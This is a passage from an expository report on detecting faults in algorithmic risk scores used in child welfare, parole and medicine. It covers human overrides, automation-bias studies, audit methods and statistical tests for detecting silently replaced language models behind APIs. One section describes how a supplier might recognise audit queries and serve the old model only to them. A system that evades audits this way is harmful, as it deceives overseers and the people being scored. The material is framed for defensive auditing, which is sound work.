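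### How the call workers responded

Call workers screened in 66% of flagged referrals, compared with 57% of those flagged in error. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that workers were more willing to override erroneous flags.

That comparison is weak evidence because wrong flags were rare. If the 57% comes from about 41 referrals, the number in the later paper, its 95% interval runs from roughly 42% to 72%, which includes 66%. The later analysis points slightly the other way. After adjusting for the reference score, type of allegation and individual call worker, Fogliato and colleagues estimated that a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. Investigators were also less likely to find that these families needed services. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but they read the pattern as a hint that the flag led some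 workers to investigate needlessly.

The evidence that workers noticed wrong scores is much stronger for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose reference score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. Among the families it investigated, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

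Missing flags made little difference to decisions either. Workers screened in about 77% of the referrals that should have had a flag, whether or not it appeared. They closed roughly 23% of the 1,958 referrals with missing flags. If the fault caused all the mismatches, workers closed about 450 referrals without the supervisor's approval that the county's rule required.

### Overriding a score without noticing a fault

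A call worker who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern. She would decide from the call and the family's records, and she would investigate more of the underestimated families because they really were at higher risk. The gap between 60% and 30% therefore shows that workers didn't simply follow the score, but not that they recognised when it was wrong.

The tool still influenced which families workers chose to investigate, even though most of the flags were missing. Before its introduction, workers had screened in 58% of the referrals that would have qualified for a flag, and afterwards they screened in 71%. (These are the 2020 figures. The 2022 paper, with a slightly different set of referrals, has 65% and 77%.) The overall share of reports they investigated hardly changed in the 2020 data, probably because the county has a limited number of investigators. Fogliato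 and colleagues suggest that the displayed scores were usually still high enough to be informative, and that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

The fault also did not affect cases at random. Queries that wrongly returned zero could remove history only from families that had some, and the researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about a case. Among referrals with the same reference score, the odds that workers screened in a referral were 1.7 times as high when its score was underestimated as when it was correct. If workers had only corrected for the error, they should have screened in both groups at similar rates. More likely, the underestimated families looked worse in ways that even the correct score did not capture. Nobody could test this by applying the fault to older cases, because neither the county nor the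 researchers managed to reproduce it.

It probably helped that the hotline's workers could open the county's data system, where the correct history was still visible, and that many of them had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The second advantage may not last, because call centres like this one have high staff turnover. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions without a tool. A fault that the staff of 2017 largely compensated for might do more harm if the team has never worked without a score.

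A worker can correct a single case without knowing why the score is wrong. Workers closed about a third of all flagged reports, nearly all of which carried a correct flag, because the score was only one of several considerations. Overriding it was routine and gave nobody a reason to call the software team. The screen also didn't show the inputs behind the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the fault if they had seen the zeros, but might equally have trusted the summary of inputs and stopped checking the records.

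The same tool had a more obvious error in its first months, when it gave newborns a score of 0. The county fixed this by the end of November 2016. Anyone can see that a 0 is wrong because it is off the scale, but a 13 that should have been a 16 doesn't look wrong.

An older study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had miscalculated. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary, judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff coped better with scores that were too low. It seems that an institution deciding which errors to worry about cannot assume that reviewers will always be better at catching errors in one direction.

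### Explaining away a surprising score

The Allegheny data contain decisions but not the reasons for them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) could study the reasons in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* because Douglas County, Colorado, recorded its caseworkers' meetings on video. The transcripts cover 207 reports of maltreatment from 41 meetings. The county randomly assigned teams to work with or without a new risk score, which also ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years. Teams with access discussed each report before looking up the score and making their final decision.

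Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. One team was undecided about a complicated report and looked up the score, but it was an 8, which didn't help them. Another caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which might have helped them interpret these numbers, but the teams never discussed it.

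If staff treat middling scores this way, an error that moves a high score into the middle understates the risk and may also lead staff to disregard the score. A family correctly scored at 19 would have caught the team's attention, but if an error lowers the score to 12, the team may act as if there were no score at all.

Teams questioned a score only when it disagreed with their decision. Caseworkers then looked for an explanation in the tool's known or supposed limits, saying that it gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, or that it lacked information about a recent divorce. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, saw that it was 15, and decided to "stick with 8".

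Many of these explanations were reasonable, since the model did not use the text of the current report, but they would have been just as convincing if the software had been broken. Some of the caseworkers also wrongly believed that the model used parents' criminal records. Staff who don't know what goes into a score can't easily tell a limitation from a malfunction. Only one kind of remark in the transcripts came close to a test of the software. Caseworkers in two discussions agreed that a previous child death in the family should produce a high score, and one of them said there was a problem if it didn't. That expectation could be wrong, but it is definite enough for a score to contradict it.

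Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and those scores were 16 and 20. They also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but this result is imprecise because there were so few reports. The 95% interval for a ten-point increase in score ranges from nearly two-thirds lower odds of an investigation to about 80% higher odds. The tool was new, the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching, and the study covers one county.

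Scores can have more influence elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score along with the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. The county also received fewer further reports of maltreatment, so following the score seems to have been worthwhile. Because the score affected these decisions, a fault that ranked the wrong children highest would probably have changed what happened to them.

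There are no known faults in the Douglas County scores. The transcripts show how caseworkers treat a score that surprises them. It seems safe to infer that they would treat a miscalculated score the same way, because nothing on their screens would have distinguished the two.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice on purpose

Experimenters can deliberately give people wrong advice, so they know what the fault affected. The results of these experiments are much less reassuring than those from Allegheny County.

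In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points among those shown predictions from a systematically biased model. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites this result as a warning against uncritical use.

Dratsch and colleagues found a far larger effect among 27 radiologists, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to one of the standard categories for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

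| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced readers typically got two or three right and very experienced readers five or six. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and most readers still followed most of the wrong ones. In a real clinic, wrong suggestions would usually be rarer, so readers would have even less reason to be suspicious. But an error in an experiment harms no patient, so the participants may have taken less care than they would at work.

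Other experiments found effects in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below its starting level. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians deferred to a modern language model even when it was wrong.

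The experiment closest to risk scoring is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which gave 20 trainee doctors written breast-imaging cases together with AI estimates of risk. The trainees had one of two levels of radiological training, and those with more training were much less prone (odds ratio 0.09) to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence against it. The sample was small and the trainees read text rather than images, so the true effect of training could be much weaker.

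### Why hotline workers resisted and radiologists did not

The form of the advice explains part of the difference. A radiologist has to choose a category, and the software suggested one, so accepting the suggestion finished the task. A hotline worker has to decide whether to investigate a family or close the report, and a score of 14 doesn't settle that, so the worker still has to think about the case. The researchers found their only hint of automation bias where Allegheny County's software did recommend an action, through the flag.

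Hotline workers could also check the advice more easily, because the missing history was in a data system they knew how to use. The radiologists had the complete image, but to check a suggested category they had to reread a difficult image and trust their own reading over the software's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the software do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

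De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the type of task as an explanation. Much of the research on automation bias is about diagnosis or the supervision of machines, where there is a correct answer. Research on people who distrust algorithms is mostly about forecasts of behaviour, which everyone expects to be wrong sometimes. Child welfare staff already assumed that a score could be wrong, whereas Dratsch and colleagues had deliberately convinced the radiologists in their study that the software was good.

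When staff see the score may also matter. Douglas County's teams formed a view before seeing it and mostly kept that view. This reduces the influence of good scores as well as bad ones. Fogliato and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether asking people for their own judgement first helps.

The studies also measure different things. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so they could attribute the fall in accuracy to the bad advice. In Allegheny County, a software fault determined which families got wrong scores, and those families' records gave staff independent grounds for concern. Some of the hotline workers' apparent skill probably comes from this difference. They might not have challenged the scores if the fault had deleted information they could not look up, or had added risk to families with unremarkable files.

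The Allegheny study supports the claim that experienced staff with time and access to the original records can make good decisions when a score is moderately too low. Institutions should therefore be wary of citing it as evidence that human review works in general.

### Small shifts are invisible case by case

Even attentive staff could hardly notice a small shift from individual cases. The Douglas County caseworkers often guessed a score before looking it up, which served as an informal check of the software. If their guesses were right on average but typically missed by 4 points in either direction, they could not tell from any one report that a fault had lowered every score by 1 point.

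With a spread of 4 points and a shift of 1, an 80% chance of detecting the fault requires about 125 guesses, or (2.8 × 4/1)², by the earlier reasoning about sample sizes. At five reports a meeting, that would take 25 meetings. Somebody would also have to write down every guess and compare the averages, which the caseworkers had no reason to do.

An organisation is better placed than its individual staff to notice wrong scores, because overrides show up in its records. If a hotline normally investigates 30% of the reports that score between 11 and 15, and the figure rises to 45% after an update, either the staff have changed their habits or the same scores now correspond to a different level of risk. Fewer than 80 reports are enough to detect a rise of that size, and the hotline doesn't have to wait two years for outcomes. But somebody has to check the records, and the method needs an earlier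 period of correct scores for comparison. If a fault has been present since the launch, as OxRec's was, the overrides it causes look like the normal rate.

### California's count of its own systems

Before an organisation can monitor its risk tools, it needs to know which ones it has. A 2023 California law requires a yearly inventory of the state's "high-risk" automated systems, meaning those that assist or replace decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in areas such as employment, health care and criminal justice. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports that 198 of 204 state agencies replied for the first inventory and that none of them declared a high-risk system.

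The next edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six high-risk systems in use. The prison and parole department has three, the state university system has two, and the employment department has one, which looks for fraudulent unemployment claims. All three bodies had taken part in the first survey, although two university campuses had not replied.

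Most of these systems must already have been in use. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the prison department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, and that the employment department's fraud detection had paused payments to 600,000 people at the end of 2020. The technology department said the number rose because this time it had met with agencies and questioned them about their answers. The rise from zero to six is therefore poor evidence of how much risk scoring California does, but it shows how unreliable a questionnaire can be when nobody follows up on the answers.

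The count of six may still be too low. Each agency decides for itself whether a system meets the legal definition, and six other agencies withdrew systems they had at first declared. The definition also lists areas of life, and the technology department notes that tax, for example, is not one of them.

### What the agencies check

The 2026 inventory includes each agency's account of its safeguards. The most relevant account covers the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses age, sex and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release on parole. It sorts people into five levels. Those at level 5 can't join certain community re-entry programmes, and parole agents supervise them under a "High Control" designation.

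Before the prison department updates the scoring software, it and the University of California, Irvine, each run the algorithm separately to check that the output is accurate. This comparison with a reference score could have caught faults like OxRec's, provided that both sides worked from the original specification. It would probably not have caught Allegheny County's fault, because two correct programs that receive the same wrong zeros will produce the same score. A check run only before updates also misses a data feed that breaks between them. The California Department of Technology records that the prison department "will solicit future contracts" for continued revalidation, so that work was still only planned at the time of the report.

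The department uses COMPAS to identify prisoners' needs and plan their rehabilitation. It periodically commissions validation studies of COMPAS from outside researchers, and staff can override the result. The department also treats the other assessment as a second opinion and checks whether the two scores agree, which could expose a gross error. However, one tool relies on a 74-question interview and the other on the criminal record, so they can disagree when both are working correctly, and staff would have to decide which disagreements were suspicious.

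A wrong score can also spread from one tool to the next. The department's parole software uses the static risk score as an input when recommending how severely to respond to a parole violation and whether to discharge someone from parole. If a fault raised the score, it could make both recommendations stricter, and a parole agent might mistake their agreement with the score for independent confirmation.

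People have the most reason to notice errors in their own scores, but the complaints process is designed for errors in the criminal record. Someone who disputes an automated static risk score must appeal to the county that reported the record, because the prison department can't change automated scores. The county has nothing to correct if the score was miscalculated from an accurate record.

### Legal duties to monitor

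California's law requires the state to list its high-risk systems and describe them to legislators. The technology department compiled the list by surveying and interviewing agencies, and did not recalculate anyone's score. According to KPBS, a separate bill that would have stopped state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated system failed in 2026. That bill would have guaranteed only that a person was involved in the decision.

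Rules in some other fields deal with the model itself. American bank regulators have told banks since 2011 to validate their models independently and to keep monitoring them in use. Since 2022, American law has allowed medical device manufacturers to get a plan for future software changes authorised in advance. They can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application each time.

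Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, suppliers of systems classed as high-risk will have to build in automatic logs once the rules for those systems apply. Organisations that use the systems will have to monitor them and normally keep the logs for at least six months. That is long enough to compare recent scores with a reference, but much shorter than Allegheny County's two-year wait for outcomes. An agency that deletes its logs after six months could therefore have outcomes but no record of how it produced the scores.

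The act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A supplier that retrains its model will know it has changed something. But this requirement alone would not have led anyone to the swapped formulas at the Dutch probation service or the family histories replaced with zeros in Allegheny County, because nobody had decided to make those changes.

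## Audits that compare a system's scores with a reference

An institution can find out that its software is giving the wrong scores without waiting for outcomes, by comparing them with reference scores from the model's specification or an earlier version. How closely it can compare them depends on what the supplier lets an auditor see.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider what an auditor can learn from access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its learned numbers, and the finished model. The same data, procedure or design can produce many models that treat individuals differently, so an auditor who has seen only these can't tell what the model in use will do. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them send the model any case and see the result, but not how the model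 arrives at it. Such access protects trade secrets, and the same test cases usually still work after the supplier redesigns the model, but it doesn't reveal why the developers made their choices.

New York City requires a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants. Cen and Alur explain that auditors must normally work from records of past use and may use test data only when there are too few records. An auditor who has only records can't resubmit an old application to see whether its score has changed.

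### Rebuilding the model from its specification

A rebuild needs the most access, because the auditor must have the full specification, including the weights, cut-offs, rounding rules and treatment of missing answers. The auditor writes a new program from this specification without looking at the supplier's code, runs both programs on the same inputs, and investigates every difference too large to be explained by rounding. The Dutch inspectors' simulation of OxRec was an audit of this kind.

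A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so one unexplained difference proves that something is wrong. The auditor only has to test one case that the fault affects. If it affects a share *q* of cases, a random sample of *n* cases will miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so about 3/q cases give a 95% chance of finding it. *XAudit*, a theoretical study of auditing (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), gives a bound of the same form for an auditor who tests cases at random.

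OxRec's wrong drug weight affected only drug users, who made up about 24% of the validation sample. Eleven randomly chosen files would have had a 95% chance of including at least one drug user. An auditor relying on outcomes would have to follow roughly 6,800 drug users for two years to detect the resulting error of about 1.7 points.

The auditor needs unrounded scores, though. For a drug user whose correct score was 10%, the wrong weight gave 9.5%, and software that displays whole percentages would show both as 10%. Checking random files is also a slow way to find rare faults. It takes about 3,000 files to find a fault that affects one case in 1,000. An auditor who has the specification can instead pick cases on either side of every rule, such as a detention of exactly six months and one a day shorter.

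A rebuild won't reveal wrong inputs if both programs receive them. It also requires an unambiguous specification. Otherwise the auditor may count a deliberate choice as an error, as with the two inputs left out of OxRec.

For a neural network, the specification must include all the numbers the network learned in training. The training data and procedure are not enough, because retraining alone causes flips.

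### Replaying stored cases

An institution without a specification can still compare two versions of a product if it can run both. It needs the inputs of past cases exactly as the software received them, along with each case's score and the version number of the software that produced it. The analyst first reruns the old version on these cases. If the scores don't match the stored ones, either the stored inputs are incomplete or the old version has changed, and the analyst must find out which before continuing. The analyst then runs the new version on the same cases and counts the flips by group and direction.

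Suppose that a replay of 10,000 cases gives these results:

| Group | Cases | Moved up to high | Moved down from high | Net change in the high category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 120 | 40 | +80 |
| B | 5,000 | 40 | 120 | −80 |
| Both | 10,000 | 160 | 160 | 0 |

Of the 160 flips in each group, 120 went up in group A and only 40 in group B. The totals don't show this difference, because the high category is the same size as before and only 3.2% of cases flipped, which could be an ordinary effect of retraining. If the direction were a matter of chance, about 80 flips in each group would go up, with a standard deviation of about 6. Both counts are more than six standard deviations from 80, so the update will almost certainly treat similar future cases from the two groups differently too. The analyst needs no statistics for the stored cases, because the replay identifies every case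 that flipped, and staff can review those cases before the new version goes live.

A replay shows what an update changed but not which version was right. In the example, the old version may have scored group A too low. A replay also can't find a fault that both versions share, and it can't be run if the new version needs an input that nobody recorded. Suppliers that host their own products may withdraw the old version on the day they release the new one. The institution can still send the stored inputs to the new version and compare the results with the stored scores, but it can no longer check that the inputs are complete.

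### Sending the same test cases at intervals

An institution can find unannounced changes by sending a fixed set of test cases to the system every night and comparing the scores with the expected ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same case, any difference means something has changed since the night before.

In a set of 50 randomly chosen cases, a fault that affects 5% of all cases has a 92% chance of affecting at least one, but a fault that affects 1% has only about a 40% chance. A larger or better-chosen set improves these odds. Sending the same set every night doesn't, because a fault that misses all 50 cases one night will miss them the next night too. If the software shows only categories, the most useful cases are those just below and just above each cut-off, because they change category with the smallest shift in score.

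If the software calculates age from a date of birth, the score for a test case should change when the person in it passes an age limit in the formula. If the institution sends test cases straight to the model, they bypass the databases that supply the inputs for real cases, and the audit will miss a query that starts to return zeros. In Allegheny County, an invented family with a known history in the county's own database could have exposed such a fault, though the county would have had to exclude that family from its statistics.

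### Watching the distribution of scores

An institution that can't send test cases can still watch the scores it already receives. Analysts often summarise a change in their distribution with the population stability index. It is the sum, over all categories or score bands, of

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

For example, suppose a tool used to put 50% of people in the low category, 30% in the medium and 20% in the high one, and the shares are now 47%, 31% and 22%:

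| Category | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 47% | 0.0019 |
| Medium | 30% | 31% | 0.0003 |
| High | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0041 |

The usual alarm level for the index is 0.1. The index is only about 0.004, even though the tool now rates a tenth more people as high risk. If the high category kept growing and the other two shrank in proportion to their size, the index would not reach 0.1 until the high category held about 34% of people, 70% more than it used to.

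The index is insensitive to small changes because it roughly squares each one, so halving a change cuts the index to about a quarter. The fixed alarm level also ignores the number of cases. With 10,000 new scores and old shares that are known precisely, chance alone would give an index of about 0.0002 on average, so an index of 0.004 is clear evidence of a real change. Charting the share of people in the high category is simpler. A rise from 20% to 22% among 10,000 people is five standard errors.

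The distribution of scores can change a lot even if nobody has changed the model. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial tool that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts in the weeks around the hospitals' first cases of COVID-19. Three weeks before, the model produced alerts for 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159); three weeks after, it did so for 21% (1,363 of 6,634). The University of Michigan paused the alerts after its nurses reported too many.

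An index based on the shares of patients with and without an alert would have risen slowly. Calculated against the shares from three weeks before the first case, it would have been about 0.03 two weeks after that case, when 15% of patients had alerts, and just over 0.1 a week later.

Some of the rise could have happened without a change in any patient's score. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had 35% fewer patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of those who remained. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, so more patients must have had high scores. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to the cancelled operations and the more serious illness of the remaining patients. They didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate.

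A faulty update in March 2020 could have produced the same chart. A hospital could have told the two explanations apart by rescoring its February patients from their original data, since an unchanged model would have given them the same scores as before.

The four methods respond differently to the same problem:

| Problem | Rebuild | Replay at each update | Nightly test cases | Distribution of scores |
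|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula has been wrong since launch | Found | Missed | Found only if the expected scores come from the specification | Missed |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Found at the next rebuild | Missed until someone runs a replay | Found if it affects a test case | Found only if the shares change enough |
| A database query starts to return zeros | Missed if both programs receive the zeros | Missed | Found only if the test cases pass through the database | Often found |
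| An update raises one group's scores and lowers another's | Found | Found | Found if the set includes affected cases | Missed if the changes cancel out |
| Patients are sicker but the model is the same | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

### Detecting a replaced language model

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. Most institutions also use these models through an API, a connection to the supplier's computers that returns answers but doesn't show which model produced them. An auditor therefore has to compare two sets of answers statistically.

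*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapts a standard two-sample test to check whether an API's answers come from the same model as a reference set. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference, such as a published copy of the model, and collects several answers to each. The API's earlier answers can also serve as the reference. The test measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. If one model produced both sets, answers from different sets should be as similar, on average, as answers from the same set.

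For the patient whom an old version labels "urgent" in 90% of runs and a new version in 80%, two runs agree 82% of the time within the old version, 68% within the new one and 74% between them. The distance between the versions is

0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02,

and it would be zero if the versions were the same. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

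For longer answers, Gao and colleagues measured the similarity of two texts by counting the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). Their test used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. It had a median detection rate of 77.4% across models that they had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden pattern that identifies machine-written text), but it detected models running at half the usual numerical precision much less often. In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (each a connection to one model at one supplier) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven didn't match the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

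*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. On smaller models, the test usually caught compression less than 20% of the time. When a supplier sent a fifth of requests to the substitute, the test detected this about 5% of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large if they ran on different software. An institution should therefore measure how well the test works on its own model and prompts before it relies on a negative result.

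An auditor who can run the reference model locally can also use a test by Zhu and colleagues, which *DiFR* (2025) describes. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks the API's answer among them by its probability under the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. Too many API answers near the bottom would suggest a different model.

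Later tests are cheap enough to run every hour. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares their averages. It detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace returned probabilities.

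Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. They asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and the other two declined to give details. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 may not have involved a new model.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without the probabilities by looking for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. Suppose that the model's internal scores for two tokens are tied and that a slight alteration adds 0.02 to one of them. The probability of that token becomes

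1 / (1 + e^(−0.02/T)),

where T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, and detecting that would take nearly 80,000 answers. At 0.01, it rises to 88%, so a handful of answers may be enough.

To find such prompts, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one for about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they tried. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. One supplier confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion, which would then have rated patients' risk at any hospital that used the endpoint for triage.

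These tests show that a model has changed, but not whether any patient's category has changed. A single step of further training may leave every patient in the same category, while a change in wording that the tests barely detect could matter if it affects the word "urgent". An alarm is therefore a reason to run stored cases again, several times each, and compare how often the model assigns each category.

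### Audits that a supplier cannot manipulate

A supplier that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise the test queries and use the old model only for those. Cen and Alur argue that an AI system behaves in an audit as it does in practice, whereas human staff can misreport how they make decisions, but this is true only if the auditor is querying the system that the institution uses.

Yan and Zhang proposed a stricter standard for audits, which Yadav and colleagues restate. Let s(h) be the property of a model h that the auditor wants to measure, such as the share of people it rates as high risk. The auditor sends a set of queries S to the model h\* and arrives at an estimate ŝ. Let V(h\*, S) be all the models of an agreed type that would have given the same answers to those queries. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if

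|s(h) − ŝ| ≤ ε for every model h in V(h\*, S).

The supplier can then switch to any other model of that type matching the recorded answers, and the estimate will still be wrong by at most ε.

It is hard to make an audit's estimate manipulation-proof. Suppose a tool rates 10,000 people, and an auditor asks for the ratings of 1,000 of them and learns that 200 are rated high risk. If the tool could follow any rule, it might rate the other 9,000 people all low or all high. The true share rated high risk could then be anywhere from 2% to 92%, so even the safest estimate, 47%, is manipulation-proof only to within 45 percentage points. An ordinary random sample would give an estimate of 20%, plus or minus about 2.5 points, but that margin assumes that the supplier doesn't treat the audited people differently.

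Knowing the type of model can greatly narrow the range of ratings it might give to untested cases. For example, an auditor may know that a tool rates people as high risk if they have at least a certain number of previous arrests. If the tool rates a person with four arrests as low risk and a person with five as high risk, the auditor can work out its rating for any other number of arrests.

Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Yadav and colleagues consider a model that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off. The supplier answers each query with the model's result and the closest case that would get a different result. The two cases differ in each input in proportion to its weight. A single query therefore shows whether the model uses sex, because the two cases have the same value for sex only if sex has no weight.

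These methods rely on the supplier answering honestly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't detect a supplier that answers every query from an entirely different model. They suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. In theory, someone could also alter a model in ways no feasible query test would find.

### Proving which model produced a score

A supplier can use cryptography to prove that the model in use is the one that was audited. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's numbers that makes it impractical to substitute another model later. An auditor examines the committed model. The supplier then attaches to each score a proof that the committed model produces that score from the given inputs. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, anyone can check it without learning the model's numbers.

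The difficulty is the computing time. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which they consider far too slow for busy servers. They also mention TOPLOC, a 2025 method that greatly reduces the overhead but still needs the supplier's cooperation. Computing times may have fallen since then.

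Risk scoring systems often handle far fewer requests than public chatbots. At five minutes per proof, an agency with 43,500 assessments a year, like the Dutch probation service, would need about 3,600 hours of computing. One suitable machine could finish that in five months. Proving a score from a formula with 13 inputs should also take much less computing than proving a language model's output.

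A proof covers only the calculation. If a database supplies zeros instead of a family's history, the supplier can still produce a valid proof that the model gives the resulting score. The institution also has to check the proofs and confirm that the commitment is the one its auditor examined.

### Comparing a new system with the one it replaces

An institution may have no reference version because the new system replaces human reviewers or a quite different tool. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose comparing the new system with the old one without knowing the right answers. They define marginal risk as the new system's risk minus the old one's. Since they can't measure either risk directly, they use indirect evidence. They compare how consistent each system's answers are when someone repeats or rewords a request, how well and efficiently each does the task, and how the systems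 fare against each other in structured games, such as trying to change each other's answers.

Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on an organisation that evaluates written applications. Two people scored each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third stepped in if their weighted totals were too far apart. The organisation was considering replacing one of the two with a language model. The researchers had the model score each application ten times with identical prompts, and also tried reworded versions. The model was consistent, but it agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, and using it changed how often a third reviewer was needed. It also shifted scores slightly in ways that might favour large vendors. The study gives no figures for these findings and covers only two of the method's four phases, so it illustrates the approach without showing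 that it works.

Chen and colleagues assume that the risk of the existing process is tolerable. If it isn't, agreement with that process is a poor guide to the new system's risk. If the current reviewers are wrong about 20% of yes-or-no decisions, a perfect replacement would agree with them 80% of the time, while an exact copy of their judgement would agree 100% of the time. Consistency has a similar limitation, since a system that gives every applicant a 3 is perfectly consistent. Disagreements between the reviewers and the new system are still useful, because experts can examine those cases instead of a random sample. But experts who look only at disagreements will miss the errors that the reviewers and the system share.

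### A faithful copy of a bad model

None of these comparisons would detect a flaw in a model that the system reproduces faithfully. A clinic that calculated the old American heart-risk scores exactly, including their overestimates of risk, would have passed a rebuild, a replay and a nightly test, and could have attached a valid proof to every score. The same is true of a hospital that correctly ran the algorithm that used the cost of care as a measure of need.

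The reference can also contain a fault. Suppose the Dutch probation service had set up a nightly test in 2019 and taken the expected scores from its live software. The test would have passed every night for six years despite the swapped formulas, and would first have failed in autumn 2025, when somebody corrected them.

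## Audits that collect the missing outcomes

To find out whether the reference itself is right, an auditor needs the outcomes missing from the records. The auditor can get some of them by checking randomly chosen cases or by looking at the caseloads of more lenient decision-makers. The auditor can also work out how much the missing outcomes could matter, or use experts' judgements in their place.

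### Random checks

Some tax authorities audit a random sample of returns as well as the suspicious ones. Suppose a tax office scores 100,000 returns for the chance of a serious error and investigates the 10,000 that score above 20%. It also investigates 1,000 returns drawn at random from all 100,000. About 900 of these will be low-scored returns that it would not otherwise have investigated. The other 100 or so add no work, because the office would have investigated them anyway.

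Suppose the tool predicts serious errors in 5% of the low-scored returns, and inspectors find them in 63 of the 900, or 7%. The 95% interval runs from 5.3% to 8.7%, so the tool's scores for this group are too low on average. The 90,000 low-scored returns probably contain between 4,800 and 7,800 serious errors, compared with the 4,500 the tool predicts. The analyst doesn't need to know how inspectors normally choose cases, because these 900 were selected at random.

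The estimate is much less precise near the cut-off. If each percentage point of risk contains 2% of returns, only about 100 of the random checks fall in the five points below 20%. The estimated error rate there has a margin of about 7 points either way, which is too wide to reveal a shift of 2 points.

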